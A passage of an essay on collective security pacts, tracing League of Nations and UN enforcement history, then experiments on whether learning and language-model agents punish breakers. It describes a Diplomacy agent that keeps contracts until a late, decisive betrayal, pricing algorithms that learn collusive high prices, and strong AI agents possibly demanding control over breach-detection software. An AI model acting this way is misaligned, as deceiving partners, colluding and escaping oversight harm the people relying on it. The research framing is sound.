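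### The League's promise

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, took effect in January 1920. In Article 10, members promised to preserve one another's territory and independence against outside aggression. The Council, a smaller body that included the great powers, would "advise" them on how to respond to an attack. Article 16, reprinted in the US State Department's annotated *The Covenant of the League of Nations*, was much stricter. A member that went to war without first trying arbitration or a Council inquiry was considered to have committed "an act of war against all other Members of the League". The others promised to cut off all trade, finance and personal contact with it immediately. But military force was optional, since the Council could only recommend what each member should send.

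As written, Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant was a punishment pact with an automatic economic penalty, but it did not cover every attack on another member. A member that had followed the Covenant's dispute procedure could, in some cases, lawfully go to war after waiting three months. If the Council could not agree on a report, members could take whatever action they thought right.

League members loosened the promise before anyone tested it. In October 1921 the Assembly, where every member had one vote, adopted nineteen resolutions on applying Article 16 (reprinted by a New Zealand newspaper in 1935 as *Economic Sanctions*). The fourth left each government to judge for itself whether anyone had broken the Covenant. Under another, an attack entitled the other members to declare war on the attacker but did not automatically put them at war. The Council could recommend a starting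 date for sanctions, and some members could delay theirs to limit their losses. The resolutions still forbade members to neglect their duties under Article 16, but a reluctant member could now avoid acting without openly breaking its promise, by deciding that there had been no breach.

Members had a practical reason for caution, because the United States never joined the League. The Senate voted 49 to 35 for the peace treaty that contained the Covenant, short of the required two-thirds majority, and many opponents objected most to Article 10. Article 16 obliged members to stop an attacker's dealings with non-members as well, so in a serious blockade the British navy might have had to turn back American ships.

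The Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance of 1923 was an attempt to strengthen the promise again. The Council would name the aggressor, apply sanctions and organise the military response, and states that had cut their armaments on schedule would get the protection of all the others. Britain rejected the treaty in 1924, fearing that it would tie down forces needed to defend the Empire. Canada worried about having to fight the United States. According to a League-era document in *Defining International Aggression*, the guarantees in Articles 10 and 16 remained so indefinite, and so dependent on unanimous votes, that a threatened state could not safely rely on them.

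### Manchuria and Ethiopia

The first major test came in September 1931, when Japan began to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China. China and Japan were both members of the League. An early resolution calling on Japan to withdraw failed because the Council needed unanimity and Japan voted against it. The League then sent a commission of inquiry. In February 1933, 17 months after the invasion began, the Assembly found against Japan, whose lone opposing vote did not count under the rules for disputes. Members agreed not to recognise the state Japan had set up in Manchuria. Some small powers wanted to use Article 16, but no great power tried to, and treating the invasion as a "dispute" let members avoid declaring a breach. Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

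Italy invaded Ethiopia, another member, on 3 October 1935, and this time the League acted quickly. Four days later, as the US State Department notes, the Council's members found that Italy had violated the Covenant. In the Assembly, 50 of the 54 members agreed to apply sanctions, while Italy, Austria, Hungary and Albania refused. Each government decided for itself, as the 1921 resolutions allowed. Most had no direct interest in Ethiopia, so their agreement is good evidence that a large group will sometimes join a punishment.

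Members of the League of Nations jointly punished Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935, but only mildly. From November, they stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods, and they withheld a few exports such as rubber and tin. They kept supplying oil, coal and steel, although Italy's army ran on imported oil. Britain also let Italian troopships use the Suez Canal to reach East Africa. An 1888 convention guaranteed passage even in wartime, but British leaders were more worried that closing the canal would start a war with Italy.

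An oil embargo on Italy would have been hard to enforce without the United States, whose companies could replace whatever League members withheld. League experts concluded in early 1936 that an embargo could take effect in about three and a half months if the Americans held their sales to their earlier level. Hitler's interpreter later recalled Mussolini saying that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. The remark is second-hand and Mussolini was flattering an ally, but it suggests that the League's sanctions left out the measure Italy feared most.

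Britain and France held back mainly because of Germany. In April 1935 they had formed a common front with Italy against German rearmament, and France in particular did not want to lose Italian support. British naval commanders expected to beat Italy but feared losing ships they would need against Japan or Germany. In December, while the League was considering oil, the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, secretly agreed to offer Italy large parts of Ethiopia in return for peace. Newspapers published the plan, and public anger in Britain forced Hoare to resign, but the League's effort against Italy did not recover. German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, which made Italy seem even more valuable. Italy captured the Ethiopian capital in May, and the League lifted its sanctions on 15 July. Despite British and French restraint, Italy later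 left the League and sided with Germany.

In the first section's inequality, p, the chance that the attacker would be punished, was close to 1, but L, the loss it would suffer, was too small. Counting how many members join in the punishment can therefore mislead about whether they have carried out a pact. The League expelled the Soviet Union only two weeks after it attacked Finland on 30 November 1939, but the expulsion required almost no sacrifice from the other members and did not stop the war.

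### The Security Council veto, Korea and Kuwait

The founders of the United Nations tried to fix the League's weakness by taking the judgement away from individual members. Under the UN Charter of 1945, the Security Council decides whether the peace has been breached and can order sanctions that every UN member must apply. Decisions on matters of substance now need votes in favour from nine of the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members can veto them by voting against: China, France, Russia (formerly the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. An abstention does not count as a veto, and purely procedural decisions cannot be vetoed.

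The veto also protects a permanent member that attacks another state. In February 2022, 11 Council members voted for a resolution condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but Russia vetoed it. The great powers insisted on this exemption as a condition of joining, and it has some logic, since enforcing a decision against one of them could lead to a world war. But it leaves the UN short of collective security in the strict sense, because the Council cannot punish the states most capable of overpowering others.

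The Security Council has twice backed a large war against an attacker. When North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council over who should hold China's seat, so he could not veto a response. The Council recommended that members help South Korea, and 16 countries sent combat troops. The United States commanded the force and supplied most of the foreign troops. The Soviet delegate returned in August and blocked further Council action. The UN force drove the invaders out and saved South Korea. But it then went beyond reversing the invasion and advanced deep into the North, which brought China, a far stronger enemy, into the war. The fighting ended in 1953 close to where it had begun.

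Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, as the Cold War was ending. The Council demanded that Iraq withdraw the same day and imposed a trade embargo four days later. In November it authorised members to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. A coalition of more than 30 countries, again led by the United States, drove Iraq out by the end of February.

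Kuwait also shows how a leader can deal with second-order free riders. Countries that did not fight, such as Japan and Germany, helped reimburse the United States, and foreign contributions covered about $54 billion of its roughly $61 billion in war costs. The United States also cut its aid to Yemen after Yemen's vote. But both the payments and the penalty depended on one very strong state that wanted to fight for its own reasons, including the region's oil. A pact of five roughly equal members might have no member able to lead in this way. If it did, the others would have to worry about what would happen if that member attacked.

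### Chain-ganging in 1914

Members of a group can also be too ready to join a war. In June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and, with a German promise of support, declared war on 28 July. Russia backed Serbia and mobilised its whole army two days later. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on Russia's ally France on 3 August, then invaded Belgium to reach France, which brought in Britain on 4 August. In about a week, a quarrel between two countries had become a war among all the great powers of Europe except Italy.

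*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) uses the term "chain-ganging" for this pattern, in which allies tie themselves together so tightly that one of them can pull the rest into a war, like prisoners on the same chain. Christensen and Snyder argue that when several great powers of similar strength depend on their allies, their response to a war depends on whether leaders think attacking or defending is easier. If leaders think attacking is easier, they expect an ally at war to be defeated quickly, leaving them exposed, so they join in at once and without conditions. If they think defending is easier, they expect the state under attack to hold out, so they leave the fighting to others. Christensen and Snyder call this "buck-passing" and find it in the 1930s.

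If this is right, willingness to punish depends partly on technology. Members of a pact would rush to help when attacks were fast and decisive, which is also when they would have the least time to check what had happened.

Historians and political scientists dispute whether 1914 fits Christensen and Snyder's theory. In *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory*, Lieber (2007) argues that German leaders deliberately chose a war for dominance in Europe, and that German planners did not expect an easy victory. If he is right, Austria-Hungary did not drag Germany into the war, and the belief in easy attack that the theory relies on was weaker than Christensen and Snyder supposed.

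The treaties also don't fit the image of a chain well. Russia had no treaty obliging it to defend Serbia, and Britain had none obliging it to fight for France, although Britain had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. Italy and Romania were allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary, but both stayed neutral at first and later joined the other side. Formal promises seem to have mattered less than what each government wanted.

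Military plans may have done more to spread the First World War than promises did. Germany's plan for fighting Russia began with an attack on France. On 1 August 1914 the German emperor briefly hoped that France and Britain would stay out, and asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke objected that nobody could improvise the movement of so many men. Officers had fixed the plan years earlier, for a situation the emperor now thought might have changed.

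### How often allies fight for each other

Political scientists have also counted how often allies keep their promises once a war begins. Sabrosky (1980), in *Interstate Alliances*, found that between 1816 and 1965 allies fought on the same side in only 27% of the cases he examined. In most of the other cases, the ally stayed out. This low figure shaped opinion for two decades.

Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, objected that many of these states had never promised to fight in the war in question. A treaty might apply only to an attack by one named country, or only in one region, or require only neutrality. They compared what states did with what each treaty required, and found that states met their obligations 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1944.

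Italy's case illustrates the difference between the two methods. Italy did not fight beside its allies, Germany and Austria-Hungary, in 1914. But their treaty, the Triple Alliance, was defensive, and the Italian government argued that it had no duty to fight because Austria-Hungary had started the war.

*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) also judged states by their specific obligations but extended the period to 2003. It found that states kept 50% of their promises overall, but the rate fell from 66% before 1945 to 22% afterwards. States kept 78% of promises to stay neutral but only 41% of promises to defend an ally, which are the closest to what a punishment pact would require.

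The table shows how patient an attacker would need to be at each of these rates, using the five-agent example from the section on grim trigger and assuming that each of the four possible punishers keeps its promise at the stated rate.

| Count | Period | Promises kept | Lowest δ that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816–1944 | 74.5% | 0.73 |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all promises | 1816–2003 | 50% | 0.80 |
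| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | 41% | 0.83 |
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | 27% | 0.88 |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, after 1945 | 1945–2003 | 22% | 0.90 |

An agent with a δ of 0.86 would keep the peace at the first three rates and attack at the last two. So the disagreement between the studies matters a good deal, even though the thresholds aren't estimates for real agents.

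All the counts probably understate how reliable allies are. An attacker prefers victims whose allies it expects to stay out, so the most dependable alliances may never be tested. For example, the Soviet Union never invaded a member of NATO, the American-led alliance, so Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's low figure for the years after 1945 includes no such war. On the other hand, states choose their allies, usually because they share an enemy. A collective security pact requires members to defend even a member they dislike, and even against a friend. They are unlikely to keep that promise more often than a promise to an ally they chose.

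### The Iran snapback

The most recent case came close to automatic punishment. In 2015, Iran agreed with six powers, including Russia and China, to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties foresaw that if Iran broke the deal, one permanent member of the Security Council could veto restoring the sanctions. The United Nations reported in 2015 that the Council had unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which solved this problem by having sanctions return after a reported breach unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

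A United Nations document (2025) sets out a procedure under which any country still party to the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The Council would then vote within 30 days on whether to *continue* sanctions relief. If the resolution failed, all the old sanctions would apply again. A veto could therefore restore the sanctions but not prevent their return. The name "snapback" comes from this feature.

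Even so, the parties could argue about who was entitled to use the snapback. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, but 13 of the other 14 Council members denied that it was still a participant, and the attempt failed.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had a better claim, and notified the Council on 28 August 2025. Russia objected that they had skipped a required dispute procedure. Analysts warned that Russia and China might obstruct enforcement even if the sanctions became legally binding again, according to Security Council Report (2025), a service that follows the Council's work. On 19 September the Council voted nine to four against continuing sanctions relief, with two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A later proposal for a six-month delay failed by the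 same margin, according to the United Nations. When the 30 days ended on 27 September, the sanctions returned without a further decision.

Russia and China argued that the snapback of sanctions on Iran was invalid and that the old resolutions had expired for good in October 2025. The sanctions committee restored with those resolutions works by consensus, so the two countries could block most of its work. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) found that in its first nine months the committee held no meetings and approved none of the eight experts proposed for the panel that was supposed to monitor violations. The committee did consider 13 requests to exempt frozen assets, and each time Russia and China wrote that they did not recognise it or consider themselves bound. According to the UN transcript of a March 2026 meeting, Russia's delegate said the two countries had blocked the Council's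 monthly programme of work for the same reason.

The United States also accused Russia of breaching the restored resolutions by repeatedly acquiring missiles from Iran and by supplying it with attack helicopters in January 2026, according to VOA, the US government broadcaster. If the accusation is true, a permanent member of the Council was arming a state it had a legal duty to help punish.

On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the expert panel's mandate. Eleven members voted for it, but *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Council had already gone a year without a panel because it could not agree on the appointments. Under the snapback, the sanctions returned unless the Council voted otherwise, but the panel meant to monitor them still needed a positive vote to continue, which a permanent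 member could veto.

The legal position has not changed since. In *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026), published on 1 October, Britain's ambassador said the sanctions bind every UN member. The same day, Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reported an American effort to replace the panel. The Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) mentions one possible model, the monitoring team that a group of states set up after Russia ended the UN's expert monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

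It is unclear how much the sanctions have changed Iran's behaviour. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026, so any effect of the sanctions is hard to separate from the effects of war. Inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium since the first strikes.

### Which obstacles AI agents would share

Some of these failures came from institutions that AI agents would not need. The US Senate kept the strongest economy out of the League, British ministers had to consider both voters and an overseas empire, and a commission took many months to investigate Manchuria. Agents could assess evidence and vote in seconds. But agents that still answer to owners could face some of the same politics, since a government that owns C could order it to stand aside when A attacks B.

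Other obstacles would remain even among agents without voters or borders. Britain and France spared Italy because they feared Germany more. C could spare A for the same reason if D seemed the greater threat, because fighting A would use up strength that C needed against D. This can arise whenever three or more parties are not equally dangerous to one another. An outsider that keeps supplying the attacker, as American oil companies supplied Italy, can also weaken a punishment, whether states or AI agents impose it.

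The veto reflects a bargaining problem. A pact depends most on its strongest members, who need it least, so they can demand an exemption as a condition of joining. Strong AI agents could also demand an exemption, perhaps as a special right to approve changes to the software that identifies breaches.

The Iran case is the most relevant to proposals to let a machine carry out the punishment. Resolution 2231 made the legal duty to punish automatic but left enforcement to governments, including two that rejected the trigger. A device that could cut off A's electricity would depend less on their cooperation. Members would still have to agree on who may report a breach and what evidence is enough, before they knew which of them the rule would be used against.

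## Whether agents trained by reinforcement learning punish, and what it achieves

Researchers cannot isolate the effect of punishment from the history of wars between states, because there have been a limited number of wars and each had many causes. With artificial agents, they can run the same conflict thousands of times and change one rule at a time. Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favors the actions that brought more reward. Nobody tells it which actions are correct, so it learns to punish others only if punishing brings it reward.

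Designers can also build punishing behavior into the agents. Experiments with such agents can show whether punishment deters attackers (the incentive premise), but not whether self-interested agents would choose to punish (the execution premise), because these agents don't choose whether to punish. Most of the experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used agents much simpler than those of 2026.

### Peace contracts in Diplomacy

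The experiment closest to a pact uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. Players move armies and fleets to try to own most of the supply centres, which are marked provinces. Everyone moves at the same time, and partners are useful because one player's unit can support another's. Players may make agreements before each move, but the rules do not oblige anyone to keep them.

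Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. They then stopped training the agents and let them make contracts for the next turn. Under a peace contract, neither party may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. An agent offers peace if its simulations of the next turn show that peace improves its chance of winning, and the contract takes effect if both parties offer it. A stricter type of contract fixes every move the two parties will make.

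In experiments by Kramár and colleagues, agents that made and kept contracts won more often than agents that could not communicate. They won up to 56% more often with peace contracts, and up to 2.5 times as often with contracts that fixed every move. But they were easy to exploit. The researchers added agents that signed contracts and then made whatever move was best for themselves, assuming the other party would keep its word. These agents won two to three times as often as the agents that trusted them.

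In one defence, an agent whose partner broke an agreement made that partner no more offers and declined all of its offers until the game ended. This greatly reduced the agreement-breakers' advantage, and in some line-ups removed it.

Punishing them worked better. Ordinarily, agent i chooses the move with the highest V_i, its own estimated chance of winning. Once agent j has broken a contract with it, a punishing agent chooses the move with the highest value of

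V_i − αV_j,

where V_j is the breaker's estimated chance of winning and α is the weight the punisher puts on lowering it. At α = 0 the agent does not punish at all, and at a very high α it cares only about making the breaker lose. Kramár and colleagues used α = 1. Suppose one move would give the punisher a 20% chance of winning and the breaker 15%, while another would give them 17% and 8%. An ordinary agent would choose the first move. The punisher chooses the second, because a difference of 9 points is better than a difference of 5. It gives up 3 points of its own chance to take 7 from the breaker.

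Like grim trigger, this punishment lasts until the end of the game. When punishers outnumbered breakers, each breaker won much less often than each punisher, so breaking contracts was no longer an advantage. This is good evidence that the incentive premise can hold in a game far more complicated than the prisoner's dilemma, as long as enough players punish.

### The breaker that waited

These breakers broke a contract whenever doing so offered even a slight gain, which usually brought on punishment early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a breaker that keeps every contract until both the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and the other players' remaining ability to retaliate is below another. They tried many pairs of thresholds, with more than 40,000 games for each pair, to find the ones that worked best for a single breaker among six punishers.

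The best version kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and still won 1.7% more often than the punishers. If every game has one winner, it won about 14.5% of games, compared with about 14.3% for each punisher. In the few games where it broke a contract, it did so on average in turn 82 of 101, and it won 53% of those games. Kramár and colleagues note that people sometimes play Diplomacy this way, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal near the end.

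A rate of 99.8% is close to complete success if the aim is honest dealing, but it is less reassuring for a peace pact, where one successful attack may be enough to destroy a member. The breaches that punishment failed to prevent were also the most rewarding, since the breaker chose moments when it had a lot to gain and the others could do little about it. Hendrycks warned about this kind of patient predator. Kramár and colleagues suggest that playing repeated games against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate, but that would not help against an attacker whose victory leaves nobody able to punish it.

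The punishers also had some incentive to stop punishing. Attacking a contract-breaker lowers the punisher's chance of winning, and punishers must attack often when many players break their contracts. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers is close to an equilibrium but not at one. If the agents kept learning, some might stop punishing or start breaking contracts. In the main experiment they could do neither, because the designers had fixed the agents' rule for responding to a breach. The result therefore supports the incentive premise but leaves the execution premise open.

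Also unlike members of a pact, each agent punished only those that had broken a contract with it. If A broke its peace with B, C carried on as before. The careless breakers faced many punishers because they had betrayed many partners, so an attacker with a single victim would have faced only one. The experiment did not test whether bystanders would join in the punishment.

### Learning whom to punish

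The Diplomacy agents knew what counted as a breach because each contract listed the forbidden moves. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that had to work this out by watching whom the others punished. In one of their games, agents collect berries and can replant the bushes in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting a single colour. But half the agents get more reward from red berries and half from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. An agent can also "zap" another with a beam that freezes it for a while. A second zap soon afterwards deducts 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for a time.

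Each agent used a public record of who could have zapped whom, and whether they did, to train a classifier that predicted whether the group would approve or disapprove of a given behaviour. The designers gave each agent a bonus for zapping those its classifier predicted the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for zapping anyone else. The agents therefore learned whom to punish, but the designers built in the motive to punish along with the group.

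Groups of these agents were more likely to settle on one colour than groups of ordinary learning agents, and they earned more even after subtracting the losses from zapping. They zapped each other about as much as ordinary agents did in the berry game, and more in a second game about cleaning up pollution, so the improvement must have come from whom they zapped.

The rule a group came to enforce depended on chance. A weak early tendency to zap agents of one colour could grow until the whole group enforced it, and some groups ended up planting mostly blue berries, which no agent preferred. The folk theorem allows for such outcomes. If the members of a pact learned its rules from one another's behaviour, they could end up enforcing a rule none of them would have agreed to. A written definition of a breach avoids that problem, though members would still have to interpret it.

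Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop the classifier from learning partway through training. When they let it continue in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell again. They could not establish the cause. Punishment may have stopped the forbidden behaviour, leaving the classifier with no new examples of agents being punished for it. The classifier may then have stopped classifying the behaviour as forbidden, allowing it to return. Another possibility is that agents were still zapping cooperators by accident and the classifier learned to recommend doing so.

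If forgetting is the cause, agents that keep learning during a long peace could lose the ability to recognise an attack. Keeping that ability fixed would prevent this, but could also leave them unable to recognise new types of attack. Sharing records would help too, since agents that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves did better than ordinary agents but worse than those with the full public record.

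### Practising on a harmless rule

Practising enforcement may help keep it working. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* that an apparently pointless rule can help agents learn to enforce and obey rules in general, including useful ones.

The preprint *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* describes the game, in which eight agents at a time gather 24 types of berry, each worth 4 points. One type is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, every further berry is worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay makes it very hard for an agent to learn which berry was responsible. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry breaks a rule and makes the eater appear a different colour to the others. An agent loses 20 points when it fires a punishing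 beam, and the agent it hits loses 35. If the target has broken the rule, the agent that fired receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. In other groups, the rule also forbids eating one harmless type of berry.

Without any rule, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With the rule, they learned in a fixed order. They stopped hitting innocent agents, then became skilled at hitting rule-breakers, and only after that began to avoid the forbidden berry. Groups that also had a pointless rule learned to avoid the poison better. Their punishments also stayed accurate once they had become so, while some groups with only the useful rule went back to punishing innocent agents.

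The pointless rule made agents lose points for eating a harmless berry, and it raised the groups' total reward only in the middle of training. Still, regular drills might be worth a similar loss to members of a pact. They could forbid some harmless act, have a member commit it from time to time, and check that the others noticed and responded. Drills would also supply examples of punishment, which are missing during a long peace. But agents in this game could identify rule-breakers by their colour and made a net gain from punishing them. A pact would have to provide its own way to identify violators and its own reward for punishing them.

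### Whether agents punish without being paid

Returning points to agents that punished defectors turned out to be decisive in an experiment in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023). The experiment simulated populations of five learning agents that played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs and could punish after each round. The punisher lost 10 points and the target lost 3. An agent that punished a defector got some of its points back, but one that punished a cooperator got none back.

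When the refund was 7 points, so that an agent lost 3 points overall by punishing a defector, no population learned to punish or to cooperate. Dasgupta and Musolesi had expected reputation to make up for this loss. Punishing a defector improved an agent's public reputation, and in some populations agents could choose their partners by reputation, so a good punisher might have attracted better partners. When the researchers raised the refund to 12 points, so that the punisher gained 2 points overall, every population learned to punish and to cooperate.

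This is the most direct evidence from trained agents against the execution premise, because nothing forced these agents to punish. But even after the smaller refund, a punisher lost as much as it took from the defector, whereas people in the public goods games of Herrmann and colleagues spent 1 token to take away 3. Agents that lost less by punishing might have learned to do it.

Dasgupta and Musolesi used the larger refund when they compared direct punishment, in which the two players judge each other, with third-party punishment, in which agents outside the pair judge them. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and allowing both produced the most cooperation and the fastest learning. A pact needs third-party punishment, because C, D and E have to respond to an attack on B.

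But the populations with direct punishment earned the most in total. Their agents widely punished cooperators early on, then learned to punish only defectors. Third-party punishers never entirely stopped punishing cooperators, and each time they did so, the punisher and the cooperator lost 13 points between them. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread so quickly in these populations that the agents met too few defectors to learn to tell them from cooperators. Populations with both types of punishment earned the least, because their agents had twice as many chances to punish cooperators.

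Rewarding agents for punishing has another weakness. As defectors became rare, agents gained less from punishing and did less of it. In populations with direct punishment and no choice of partners, defection then increased again, followed by punishment, in small cycles. If a pact rewarded members only for punishments they carried out, their readiness to punish could decline in the same way during peace. The standing fund that Sigmund and colleagues modelled would avoid this.

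Later work has tried to reduce how much agents lose by punishing others. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, designed agents that learn to judge how serious a defection was and punish serious ones harder. The agents also vary the probability that they punish, so that they lose less on punishment that has no effect. The method outperformed earlier ones in several games. It reduces the incentive to stop punishing, though the designers still supplied the formula that turns a defection into a penalty. In a pact, leaving some breaches unpunished would also weaken deterrence, as unreliable punishers do.

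### Price wars that nobody programmed

The best-known case of agents apparently learning to punish without being specially rewarded for it comes from economics. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two competing firms, each with its prices set by a simple learning algorithm called Q-learning. Q-learning keeps a table of how much each action seems to be worth in each situation and updates one entry at a time. In each round, both firms chose one of 15 prices after seeing the previous round's prices. The algorithms could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market.

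Calvano and colleagues trained pricing algorithms by reinforcement learning, and after hundreds of thousands of rounds the algorithms usually settled on high prices. Their profits above the competitive level were 70 to 90% of the extra profit a perfect monopoly would earn. The researchers then forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single round. The rival lowered its price in response, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the price cut was unprofitable for the algorithm that made it.

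The algorithms never learned grim trigger, the strategy of punishing any price cut forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that each algorithm occasionally tries a random price while it is learning, so one would eventually have cut its price by accident and set off a permanent price war. Only algorithms whose strategies returned to cooperation after a punishment could keep cooperating despite such accidents. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows mathematically that Q-learning can learn grim trigger under certain conditions, so the result depends on the set-up.

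*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) found that the most successful Q-learners used "win-stay, lose-shift", repeating an action that went well and changing one that went badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, if A defects against B, A does well and defects again, while B does badly and switches to defecting. Both then do badly, so both switch back to cooperation. The punishment lasts only one round, so the rule protects B only if A loses more in a round of conflict than it gained from the attack.

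Other results fit the theory of repeated games. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the extra profits fell from over 80% of the possible gain to 16%. The extra profits also fell as firms were added, from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four, and the price wars became longer and generally harsher. Cooperation weakened most when one firm entered and left the market at random. Punishments were then mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizable share of cases. A pact whose members come and go might have similar problems.

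Economists dispute whether these price wars are punishment. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that the algorithms also started price wars after a rival *raised* its price, which does a competitor no harm. Some pairs of algorithms settled on outcomes worse than ordinary competition and penalised any move away from them. Lambin argues in separate work that prices end up high because the algorithms learn at the same time, and that the apparent punishment is spurious.

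*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reviews further objections. Algorithms that cannot punish have also arrived at high prices. Strategies that are neither an equilibrium nor a punishment scheme can also produce a brief price war that makes a price cut unprofitable. To rule this out, researchers would have to check every possible departure by either firm. They have done so for a market with two prices, but with 15 there are too many strategies to check. In a later paper, Calvano and colleagues defended their interpretation by pointing to the price wars and the effect of the discount factor.

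*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) also found punishment, using a different learning method. Punishment followed a price cut in every run included in the analysis, and it was more consistent than under Q-learning. But the analysis excluded runs in which cutting the price was profitable. About 20% of the excluded runs also contained punishment, but it was too weak to deter the cut, and more training did not strengthen it. The result is therefore better evidence that agents learn to punish than that their punishment reliably deters price cuts.

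Even if Calvano and colleagues are right, firms in a price war have a reason to punish that C, D and E would lack. A price cut takes customers from every rival, so each firm that punishes is a victim, and it wins some of its customers back by lowering its own price.

The dispute also affects how to test a pact. Forcing one agent to attack and checking that the others strike back would not be enough, because agents that respond the same way to a harmless change would also pass. The pricing algorithms that started a price war after a rival raised its price, for example, would have passed.

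## Whether language-model agents punish, and what it achieves

Unlike a pricing algorithm, which learns only from the prices and profits it encounters, a language model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, much of it about revenge, law and fairness. It can also read the terms of a pact before it acts. Its developers then train it further, for instance to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. It may therefore have habits of punishing or forgiving even in a game it has never played, and those habits are hard to predict from the payoffs. To identify them, researchers have put language models into experiments that economists designed for people, mostly public goods games in which players can pay to take money from one another.

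### Choosing to live under sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven copies of the same model a choice between two groups, only one of which allowed sanctions. Agents could change groups in each of the 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's project, which multiplied them by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the members. In the group with sanctions, agents could then spend up to 20 further tokens on punishing or rewarding one another. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target 1. Each agent would end a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and with 40 if nobody contributed. The prompts included the rules but no goal, and the agents could not talk to one another.

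| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | over 99% | 0% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
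| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The last three, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, free-rode much more than the others. People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. GPT-4o, which almost never punished, earned the most per round.

The o3-mini result shows how much punishment can reduce earnings. At an average contribution of 12.6, each agent would have earned about 47.5 tokens a round if nobody had punished. Each earned 37 instead, less than if nobody had contributed. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishment must have caused the loss of about 10 tokens. The figure comes from a single run, but Sigmund and colleagues noted the same problem in short experiments with people.

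It is unclear whether the threat of punishment caused any of the cooperation. GPT-4o contributed well without it, and the models that chose the group with sanctions may have been inclined to contribute anyway. A voluntary pact could likewise attract agents that are already inclined to cooperate, since those most likely to attack can stay out, as o1-mini usually stayed out of the group with sanctions.

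### The same game with and without punishment

A clearer test is to run the same model through the same game twice, allowing punishment in only one of the runs. Teo (2026) did this in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, using Herrmann and colleagues' four-player game and six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of small open models. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

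| Parameters | Final-round contribution without punishment | Final-round contribution with punishment | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
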